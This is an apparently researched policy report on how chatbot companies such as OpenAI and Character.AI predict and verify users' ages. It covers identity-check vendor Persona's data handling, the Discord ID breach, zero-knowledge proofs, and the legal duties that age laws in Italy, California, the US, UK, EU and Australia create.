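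Rescorla and colleagues warn that age prediction could also discourage people from deleting their chats. If the 35-year-old from the earlier examples deleted her conversations about her mortgage and her shifts but kept the ones about algebra, the remaining chats would make her seem younger. OpenAI says it removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for safety, legal duties and data it has already separated from the account. It gives no deletion period for age estimates, so an estimate might outlast the chats it was based on.

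OpenAI also uses the result to withhold advertisements from users it predicts are minors. It has not said whether its model estimates which age group an adult belongs to, such as the thirties, or whether that estimate could influence which advertisements the adult sees.

### Two ways to refuse

A user who doesn't want OpenAI to analyse her habits can stop age prediction by verifying her age, but she then has to send Persona images of her face, her passport or both. Some accounts don't have this option. She can also object by emailing OpenAI.

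In Europe, users have a right to object when a company relies on "legitimate interests", a legal ground for using personal data without consent. OpenAI relies on this ground when no law requires it to estimate users' ages. Its US policy does not list a right to object, but its help page gives all users an address for objections.

OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to an account after a user successfully objects to age prediction. If OpenAI stopped predicting her age, it would have less evidence that she was an adult, and it might restrict her account under its policy of treating users as minors when it is unsure of their age. A separate setting, "Improve the model for everyone", controls whether OpenAI can use her data to improve its models, but OpenAI doesn't present it as a way to refuse age prediction.

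OpenAI could let users turn off age prediction if they accept the teen experience. An adult who mainly uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets might gladly do this, and would not have to submit a selfie to prove their age. Minors who chose this option would get the protections meant for them, so it would not create a new way around the rules.

### Do people tell the chatbot less?

No study appears to have measured whether people hold back when they know a chatbot estimates their age from the topics they raise, though some probably do. A 16-year-old pretending to be an adult might avoid asking about a problem at school, even if he badly needed advice. Some adults might instead reveal more, mentioning a mortgage or a marriage to avoid being taken for teenagers.

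The closest evidence comes from age checks on pornography sites. Rescorla and colleagues cite British polling in which fewer than 15 per cent of adults said they would be likely to show any proof of age to visit such a site. Adult sites have reported that fewer than 10 per cent of users complete the checks. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, reported that its traffic from Louisiana fell by 80 per cent after the state made age checks compulsory.

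Some of those lost visitors were minors, and others probably used software that hides their location. People also have more reason to want anonymity on a pornography site than on a chatbot where they already have an account. The figures suggest that many adults would rather give up a service than prove their age, but they don't measure what people would leave out of a conversation.

### What happens to a selfie or passport

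According to Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026), the company may collect not only photos and documents for an age check, but also the user's IP address, device type and approximate location, how long they take to finish the check, and whether they copy and paste. For some checks, Persona may also consult mobile networks, credit bureaus or government registers. OpenAI mentions only the selfie and the identity document, and does not say whether Persona uses any of these outside sources to check ChatGPT users.

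By default, Persona deletes all personal data as soon as it has a result. Its clients can tell it to keep some data longer to investigate fraud. Both chatbot companies give a longer retention period than the default.

| | OpenAI | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| How long Persona keeps an identity document | Up to seven days | One week, according to PiunikaWeb |
| How long Persona keeps a selfie | Up to seven days | Not reported |
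| What the chatbot company receives | A date of birth or an age estimate | Not the document; the exact result is not reported |

Persona may delete documents sooner than seven days, but the longer it keeps them, the more a thief could steal in a breach. If Persona checked 10,000 documents a day for one client, a thief could steal about 70,000 at any time if it deleted them after a week, compared with almost 11 million if it kept them for three years. Three years is the longest that Persona's terms allow it to keep face scans from identity checks, which are a separate service from age checks.

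OpenAI's seven-day promise covers the document and the selfie but doesn't explicitly cover the technical data that Persona may collect with them. Anyone who obtained the selfie could also use commercial facial recognition software to look for the person's name.

OpenAI could ask Persona for less information. It needs a 17-year-old's date of birth to know when he turns 18, but for a 35-year-old, "18 or over" would be enough. OpenAI says it uses the information it receives only as its privacy policy describes, which is a loose limit. The US policy lists information from age checks with other personal data, and gives personalised advertising as one of the purposes for the whole list. The European policy doesn't list age-check information among the data used for personalised advertising, but it does list account information, such as the date of birth a user enters at sign-up.

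Character.AI's general privacy terms were even looser in October 2025. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a statement that the company might share data with unnamed "vendors, affiliates, advertising partners". The centre worried that smaller companies might be tempted to profit from the data they gather for age checks. Since Character.AI says it never sees users' identity documents, this concern applies more to what it infers from their chats and choice of characters.

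Persona's policy also contains a class action waiver that requires US residents to bring claims against the company individually, including claims about facial scans. If a court enforced the waiver after a leak, few of the people affected would pursue their own case over a single selfie.

### Identity documents exposed at Discord

Discord announced on 3 October 2025 that someone had gained access to its customer service records and wanted a ransom. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) estimated that the breach may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which a contractor had used to review appeals about age. The records also included names, email addresses and messages to support staff.

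The size of the breach and the blame for it are in dispute. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports the hackers' claim that they took more than two million document photos. Discord dismissed the hackers' figures as part of the extortion attempt. According to BeyondMachines' *Discord reports breach at third-party customer service provider exposing user information* (2025), Discord blamed the contractor, 5CA, which denied that anyone had compromised its systems and suggested that human error might be the cause.

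This case shows a risk of having people review appeals. Staff need to see the evidence, and support systems tend to keep what users send. OpenAI's seven-day promise applies to documents that users upload to Persona. It does not mention a passport photo that an adult emails to OpenAI's support staff after failing the selfie check. A company that adds human review should give users a separate place to upload documents and delete them once it decides the appeal.

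### The concerns about Persona

In early 2026, Discord briefly tested Persona's age checks on a small number of users. Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, found that Discord had given conflicting accounts of how long users' documents would be kept. Discord announced that vendors would delete documents "in most cases, immediately after age confirmation", but told British users on a help page, since removed, that Persona would store their information for up to seven days. Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, told Gioino that Persona had deleted the data immediately after each check. All three statements could be true if seven days was a maximum, but users could not have known that when they sent their documents.

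On 16 February 2026, security researchers reported finding readable source code for Persona's web pages on a publicly accessible server. One of them, vmfunc, put the amount at 53 megabytes in *the watchers, pt. 2*. The code listed 269 possible checks, including some that compare faces with watchlists or search for news linking a person to terrorism or espionage.

In *Post-incident review*, Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, wrote that the server was a test site with no customer data, and that the files only made it easier to read code that every visitor's browser already downloads. Persona took the site down 24 minutes after its security team learned of the report. An engineer had created the site 12 days earlier. Harris conceded that Persona had no clear policy on such files and too few safeguards on its test sites. Nobody appears to have shown that the incident exposed a user's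 selfie or passport, so it was much less serious than the Discord breach.

ChatGPT users have more reason to ask which of the 269 checks Persona runs on them. Persona told Malwarebytes that no client uses all of them (*Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2026). According to The Blaze, a conservative American outlet, Song published an email stating that OpenAI does not use Persona's biometric watchlist checks or its checks for politically exposed persons, such as senior officials. These denials are credible and specific, but they come from the company under scrutiny. OpenAI could help by publishing a list of the checks it uses.

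Another complaint came from a writer at The Local Stack, who verified his identity on LinkedIn through Persona and then read in Persona's privacy policy that the company could train its AI on images of identity documents without asking for consent. According to SOFX, Song replied that Persona uses no personal data for training, deletes biometric data immediately and deletes other personal data within 30 days. Persona's current policy, dated April 2026, also rules out training on personal data. If the writer quoted the earlier policy correctly, it allowed Persona to train on personal data, though Song says the company did not do so.

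Some critics also objected to Persona's investors, who include Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. Thiel co-founded Palantir, a data analysis company that works for the US government. Song told Gioino that Persona had no ties to Palantir or to the US immigration enforcement agency.

### Is prediction less intrusive than checking everyone?

Defenders of age prediction can argue that it spares most adults from showing a document. In the earlier example of 900 million adult users and a 5 per cent error rate, at most 45 million adults would need to send a selfie or document, instead of all 900 million.

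A leaked age prediction would also do less harm than a leaked ID. A thief who stole OpenAI's records would gain little from the label "probably an adult", because the conversations stored with it would reveal far more. But a stolen photo of a passport could help the thief impersonate its owner.

A document check usually happens once, and the user knows what she is handing over. Age prediction continues for as long as she uses the account, and she can't see which conversations influenced the result. It also affects people who would never have agreed to it.

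Age prediction is probably the less intrusive choice for most adults, as long as the company uses only data it already holds and doesn't keep that data for longer. It loses much of this advantage if the company collects more data. Rescorla and colleagues found too little public information to tell whether age prediction was leading services to build more detailed profiles or store them for longer. OpenAI could partly resolve this question by publishing how long it keeps the data behind each estimate.

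### Proving only that a user is over 18

When an outside company checks a user's age, it ordinarily learns about the user and which service she wants to use, while the service learns the result. Rescorla and colleagues point out that nothing technical stops the two companies from matching their records, and that the user could not tell if they did.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. It is a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. If ChatGPT accepted such proofs, the 35-year-old could use one as follows:

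1. A government agency that already knows her date of birth puts a digitally signed credential on her phone. The agency does not learn where she will use it.
2. ChatGPT asks her phone to prove that she is at least 18.
3. The phone calculates a proof that it holds a genuine credential with an early enough date of birth. Her name and the date stay on the phone.
4. ChatGPT checks the proof against the agency's public key. It learns that she is over 18 and perhaps which country issued the credential.

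Other methods fall between this and an ordinary document check. Discord says its video selfie check now runs entirely on the user's device, so no image leaves it, but Rescorla and colleagues cite Discord's face check as an example of one that synthetic faces could easily fool. According to Persona's *Controller Privacy Policy*, the company's Relay product confirms a single fact, such as a person's age, and then deletes the supporting information. Biometric Update reports that Song has said Persona should ideally not know what a user is doing online.

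| Method | What the checker or issuer learns | What the chatbot company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Document check through Persona | Her name, date of birth and face, and that she uses the chatbot | Her date of birth, in OpenAI's case |
| Selfie check through Persona | Her face, and that she uses the chatbot | An age estimate, in OpenAI's case |
| Selfie check on her own device | Nothing from the image | Her estimated age or age group |
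| Zero-knowledge proof | Nothing new; the issuer already knows who she is | That she is over 18 |

A zero-knowledge proof of age would keep a user's face and passport out of another company's records, and a thief who broke into the server that checks the proofs would not find the user's identity there. The user's chats would still not be anonymous, because their ChatGPT account is linked to their email address and perhaps their bank card.

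These credentials also exclude people without a suitable phone or government ID, and a teenager could get around the check by borrowing a parent's unlocked phone. Rescorla and colleagues suggest offering the credentials alongside other methods. A 19-year-old with a digital ID could then prove his age without a selfie, and people without a digital ID could still use Persona.

In July 2025, the European Commission released a prototype of an app meant to let people prove they are over 18 without giving a website their name or date of birth. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain were the first countries to test it. The app is meant to fill this role until the EU's digital identity wallets can, and EU countries are due to offer those wallets by the end of 2026. OpenAI's help page does not list the app as a way to verify age on ChatGPT. Even in Italy, one of the test countries, Persona may ask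 users for both a live selfie and a government identity document.

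## What does the law require, and does predicting age create new duties?

Predicting that a user is a minor can create legal duties, depending on the law. Some laws protect only users whom the company knows to be minors. Others apply when the company has good reason to believe a user is a minor, and some cover any service that minors are likely to use. A prediction matters most under laws that depend on what the company knows or believes, because the company may learn something it then has to act on. Few of these laws mention age prediction, so its legal effect often depends on how they are interpreted.

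### Italy's orders and the 60-day deadline

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, raised the issue of children's ages with OpenAI long before the company began predicting users' ages. According to a Rome court judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy on 30 March 2023, after press reports of a data breach. It suspended the ban on 11 April on the condition that OpenAI ask users' ages at sign-up and plan a system, due by 30 September, to exclude children under 13 and anyone aged 13 to 17 without parental consent. When ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April, Fortune (2023) described screenshots of a button asking users to confirm their age.

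On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for several alleged breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. One charge was that OpenAI had no system to verify ages. The Garante relied on Articles 24 and 25, which require any company handling personal data to build suitable safeguards into its service, so it did not have to show that OpenAI knew about a particular child. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and told SecurityWeek it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned.

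The Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, holding that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland once Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024. The Italian case was still open at that point, and under the GDPR a company with a single EU base deals mainly with that country's authority. PPC Land (2026), citing two legal scholars, notes that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The judgment therefore doesn't establish that asking for a birth date is enough.

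OpenAI still requires users in Italy to verify their ages. After age prediction launched, PC Gamer quoted an OpenAI notice that gave them 60 days from the first prompt before "certain features" stopped working. An undated post on OpenAI's forum, *Account disabled*, quotes a harsher email in which OpenAI said it had disabled a user's account because they had not verified their age within 60 days of signing up. The current help pages don't specify a number of days, but they confirm that OpenAI deactivates the accounts of users who miss Italy's deadline.

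OpenAI attributes the check to Italian legal requirements without naming one. The most likely source is the Garante's 2023 order, because the court annulled only the 2024 decision. The age groups also match. OpenAI's *My account was deactivated because I didn't verify my age in time* explains that adults verify themselves, while users aged 13 to 17 need a parent or guardian to do it. The 2024 decision also had a 60-day period, but according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), that was for submitting plans for a public awareness campaign.

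Age prediction alone does not meet the Italian requirement as OpenAI applies it. An adult may have to verify her age even if the system has never flagged her as a possible minor. If she misses the deadline, she can recover her account through Stripe, but OpenAI warns that this does not change whether ChatGPT treats her as a teenager. If the 35-year-old from the earlier examples lived in Italy, she might need one check with Stripe to reopen her account and another with Persona to leave the teen experience.

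### When the company must know

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. It covers "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Character.AI clearly fits this definition. ChatGPT probably does too, since the law exempts productivity chatbots only if they are used for nothing else.

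The text in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) gives companies three duties towards a user they know is a minor:

- They must tell the user that they are interacting with AI.
- They must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.
- They must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

SB 243 does not define "knows", and no court appears to have decided whether a prediction counts as knowledge. A family could argue that OpenAI acted on its belief that the user was a minor when it emailed the user, restricted the chatbot and withheld advertisements. OpenAI could reply that it only suspected this. In one of the earlier examples, only 49 per cent of flagged users were minors. A flag from that system would hardly be knowledge, but a reliable score of 99 per cent for one user would come much closer.

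This dispute matters little if every flagged user gets the protections that SB 243 requires. It matters more if a company has strong evidence that a user is a minor and does nothing, as happened when Common Sense Media's testers told ChatGPT they were 13. A company that knows only that its system misses 12 per cent of minors is in a different position, because that figure does not identify any of them.

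A law whose duties depend on what a company knows can also reward companies for not finding out their users' ages. A company that never estimates ages has less information that could oblige it to act, so it may owe fewer duties than a competitor that tries to find its underage users.

The federal children's privacy law, COPPA, has a similar weakness. It requires parental consent before a company collects personal data from children under 13, but only if the service is directed at children or the company actually knows that a user is under 13. A prediction that a user is under 18 doesn't establish that the user is under 13, since he may well be 16. A user who writes that he is 12 gives the company much better evidence.

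COPPA could also discourage age checks, because a check may itself collect a child's data before a parent consents. In February 2026 the FTC announced that it would not bring COPPA cases against general-audience services that collect data solely to determine age and meet certain conditions, such as deleting the data promptly. This policy fits a selfie check better than age prediction, which mostly reuses data the company collected for other purposes and intends to keep. The policy does not require companies to check ages or to treat uncertain users as children.

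### When good reason to believe is enough

From 1 January 2027, California's Digital Age Assurance Act, known as AB 1043, will give app developers age information that they cannot lawfully ignore. When someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system must ask for the main user's age or birth date, but nobody has to check that the answer is true. The operating system then sends apps a signal that places the user in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over. According to the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the purpose is to let developers rely on this signal when they comply with other California laws.

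California amended the act in September 2026. Under the new text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), a developer that receives a signal is legally considered to have "actual knowledge" of the user's age group, even if it deliberately disregards the signal. That knowledge extends to the same user's account on the developer's website.

If the developer has "clear and convincing" internal information that the user's age differs from the signal, it must go by that information instead, and it counts as knowing the age group the information indicates. The act's examples all involve age information that someone has shared, such as an account holder's statement about the person using the account. They do not include predictions, but the list is not exhaustive.

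In American courts, clear and convincing evidence must show that a fact is highly probable, not just more likely than not. A system that flags users with a 20 per cent probability of being a minor can flag someone who is four times as likely to be an adult, so that flag would not meet the standard. A 99 per cent score might, if the scores had proved accurate. A cautious company can therefore restrict many accounts without legally knowing that their owners are minors, but a very confident prediction may require it to override a device's report that the user is an adult.

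The signal could also help adults. If the 35-year-old's phone reports that she is over 18, OpenAI will have to treat that as the main indicator of her age, though the act does not appear to stop a company from choosing to restrict her anyway. If the phone wrongly reports that she is 15, her passport should be convincing enough to override it. But the act gives her no right of appeal. It also bars companies from prompting users to change their age information, so she may have to discover the wrong setting herself.

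The digital rights group EFF (2026) expects fines of up to $7,500 per affected child to push operating system providers and app stores to verify ages through more document checks and face scans. The act reduces that pressure by protecting companies from liability for a wrong signal if they make a good-faith effort. The legislature dropped a plan to extend the system to browsers and websites, which EFF welcomed, so a company may get no signal for someone who has never installed its app.

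In the EU, the Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing a user advertisements based on profiling once they are aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. A strong age prediction could provide that certainty. But the act does not require platforms to process extra personal data to find out whether someone is a minor, so a company does not have to start predicting ages to comply with this rule.

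### When offering the service is enough

On 10 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119, which replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors. Its main part, Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine. OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

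Under Adam's Law, a companion chatbot company can no longer wait to act until it knows that a user is a minor. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires it either to determine users' ages from the AB 1043 signal or to give every user the protections meant for children. If it chooses the signal but cannot determine a user's age from it, it must use a test from California's law on addictive social media feeds. That test, in Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27001*, is whether the company has "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". Companies that bar minors must determine ages too, so the requirement would cover Character.AI.

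Age prediction alone will not satisfy Adam's Law where a signal is available. It might satisfy the fallback test, for example when someone uses ChatGPT only in a browser. Neither law settles whether it does, but California's attorney general can issue regulations on the test. Adam's Law also requires companies that admit minors to publish a general account of how they identify "a user likely to be a child", which suggests that legislators expected some age estimation.

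If a company has no signal and cannot reasonably conclude that a user is an adult, it will probably have to treat that user as a child. California would then have written a default-to-minor policy into law. The child settings are also stricter than those of ChatGPT for Teens:

- The chatbot does not remember earlier conversations, with some flexibility for users aged 16 and 17.
- It sends no push notifications.
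- A session lasts no more than one hour.
- Total use is limited to two hours a day.

Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings for a child. A wrongly flagged adult has no such parent, so she would keep the limits until the company established her age. The two-hour daily limit equals the average use that Infobae reported for Character.AI, so an adult with above-average use would quickly notice it.

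The penalties all concern harm to children. Prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation, and a child who suffers harm can sue under some provisions. The text gives a wrongly restricted adult no right to appeal or claim damages. A company that wants to limit its legal risk therefore has a reason to set a low cut-off for treating users as minors, even if this restricts far more adults than minors.

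From January through June 2027, California seems to require neither SB 243's three-hour reminders nor their replacements. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) explains that Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most of its requirements start on 1 July. SB 1119 sets no later date for deleting the old duties. The duty to maintain a suicide-prevention protocol for all users continues throughout.

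California has also considered banning some chatbots for children. In 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably cause certain harms. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) quotes his concern that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors. He signed a four-year ban on toys with chatbots for children under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). The toy ban doesn't require age prediction because it applies to the product regardless of who buys it.

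The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go further than Adam's Law. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify the age of every account holder. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts until their owners provided verifiable age data, and a stated birth date would not count. Age prediction alone would probably not count either, because it does not require the user to provide anything. The bill does not appear to have become law.

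Australia ties its age checks to particular content. Industry codes that the eSafety Commissioner registered in September 2025 have applied to AI companions since March 2026. Companies whose chatbots can produce sexually explicit material, or material that promotes suicide or self-harm, must check users' ages before giving them access to it. The codes give companies some choice of method, so age prediction may qualify, though not for new accounts. A user whose age is uncertain should not get this material but can still use the chatbot for other things.

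The UK's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, covers chatbots that search several websites, let users share content with one another or generate pornography. A private conversation with a chatbot that does none of these things can fall outside the Act. Covered services that allow pornography or content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders must use "highly effective" age checks to keep children from it. The regulator, Ofcom, accepts facial age estimation and document checks. It did not include behavioural prediction among its examples in 2025. A company relying on prediction alone would therefore have to show that its method was accurate, robust, reliable and fair, and no chatbot company has published enough evidence to show that.

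A company can also face penalties under British privacy law for weak age checks. The law firm Legance (2026) reports that the UK's data protection regulator penalised Reddit heavily for relying solely on users' stated ages. In the regulator's view, Reddit had no valid legal basis for processing the data of children under 13. The same reasoning could also apply to a chatbot that admits children who enter a false birth date.

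If minors can use an online platform, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the platform to protect their privacy, safety and security. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores users' content and makes it public. That definition could cover a service where people publish characters for others to use, but it fits a private chat with an assistant poorly. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines call for age verification where the risks are high, as with pornography, and accept age estimation for some lesser risks. They do not require a platform to treat every user whose age is uncertain as a minor.

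### Rights for wrongly flagged adults

European adults have more ways to challenge a prediction than Californians. The GDPR lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected, which probably covers a label that treats a 35-year-old as a minor. Article 22 also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the GDPR allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the person can ask for human review and contest the result.

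The EU's highest court interpreted this right broadly in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that calculating a probability can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on that probability. So a chatbot company could not avoid Article 22 just by describing its age estimate as a probability.

It is harder to say whether the effect on the user is significant enough for Article 22 to apply. For most adults, losing violent role play on ChatGPT probably isn't, but losing a paid Claude account used for work might be. If Article 22 applies, an appeal that accepts only a selfie or passport may be inadequate, because the user can't explain, for example, that she was asking about her son's homework.

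The UK's Online Safety Act requires services to let users complain if a wrong assessment of their age has cut them off from content. This duty applies only to services and age checks within the act's scope, and it does not guarantee a particular result.

| Law | Does age prediction alone satisfy it? | Must uncertain users be treated as minors? | Can adults challenge a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
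| Italy's requirement, as OpenAI applies it | No | They may lose access after the deadline | Yes, under the GDPR |
| California, SB 243 (until the end of 2026) | It requires no age check | No | No specific right |
| California, AB 1043 (from 2027) | No; apps must request the signal | No | No specific right |
| California, Adam's Law (from 2027) | Perhaps, if there is no signal | Probably | No specific right |
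| US, COPPA | It requires no general age check | No | No specific right |
| US, GUARD Act (bill) | Probably not | Their accounts would be frozen | They could verify their age |
| Australia's codes | Perhaps | Only for restricted material | Unclear |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Only if "highly effective" | Only for the most harmful content | Yes, by complaint |
| EU, Digital Services Act and GDPR | Perhaps, for lesser risks | No general rule | Yes; human review only for significant automated decisions |

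### Age checks and the First Amendment

American age-check laws must also survive constitutional challenges, because they can deter adults from lawful reading or speech. The leading case is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. In June 2025, the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires age verification on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority accepted the burden on adults as incidental to keeping minors from material they have no right to see.

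A general chatbot is a harder case because a check on every user would restrict much more than pornography. Most of what ChatGPT writes about algebra, recipes or family quarrels is lawful for a 15-year-old. In December 2025, a federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked a state law that required app stores to verify the age of everyone who downloaded an app. He compared the law to making bookshops check the age of every customer at the door. The ruling was preliminary, and higher courts may disagree.

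The technology industry group NetChoice sued over California's law on addictive feeds, including its requirement that companies reasonably determine users' ages, which is the test that Adam's Law borrows. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to rule on that requirement because it was not yet in force and California had not finalized the regulations. Once the requirement takes effect in January 2027, a new challenge could affect chatbots as well as social media.

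No court appears to have ruled on a law that requires chatbots to check ages. The GUARD Act would be easier to challenge in court than Adam's Law, because it would make every adult verify their age before asking a chatbot anything. An adult can usually satisfy Adam's Law by stating an age, which nobody checks. But if EFF is right that companies will respond to such laws by asking for documents and face scans, courts may have to decide whether the law or the companies' own caution caused that burden.
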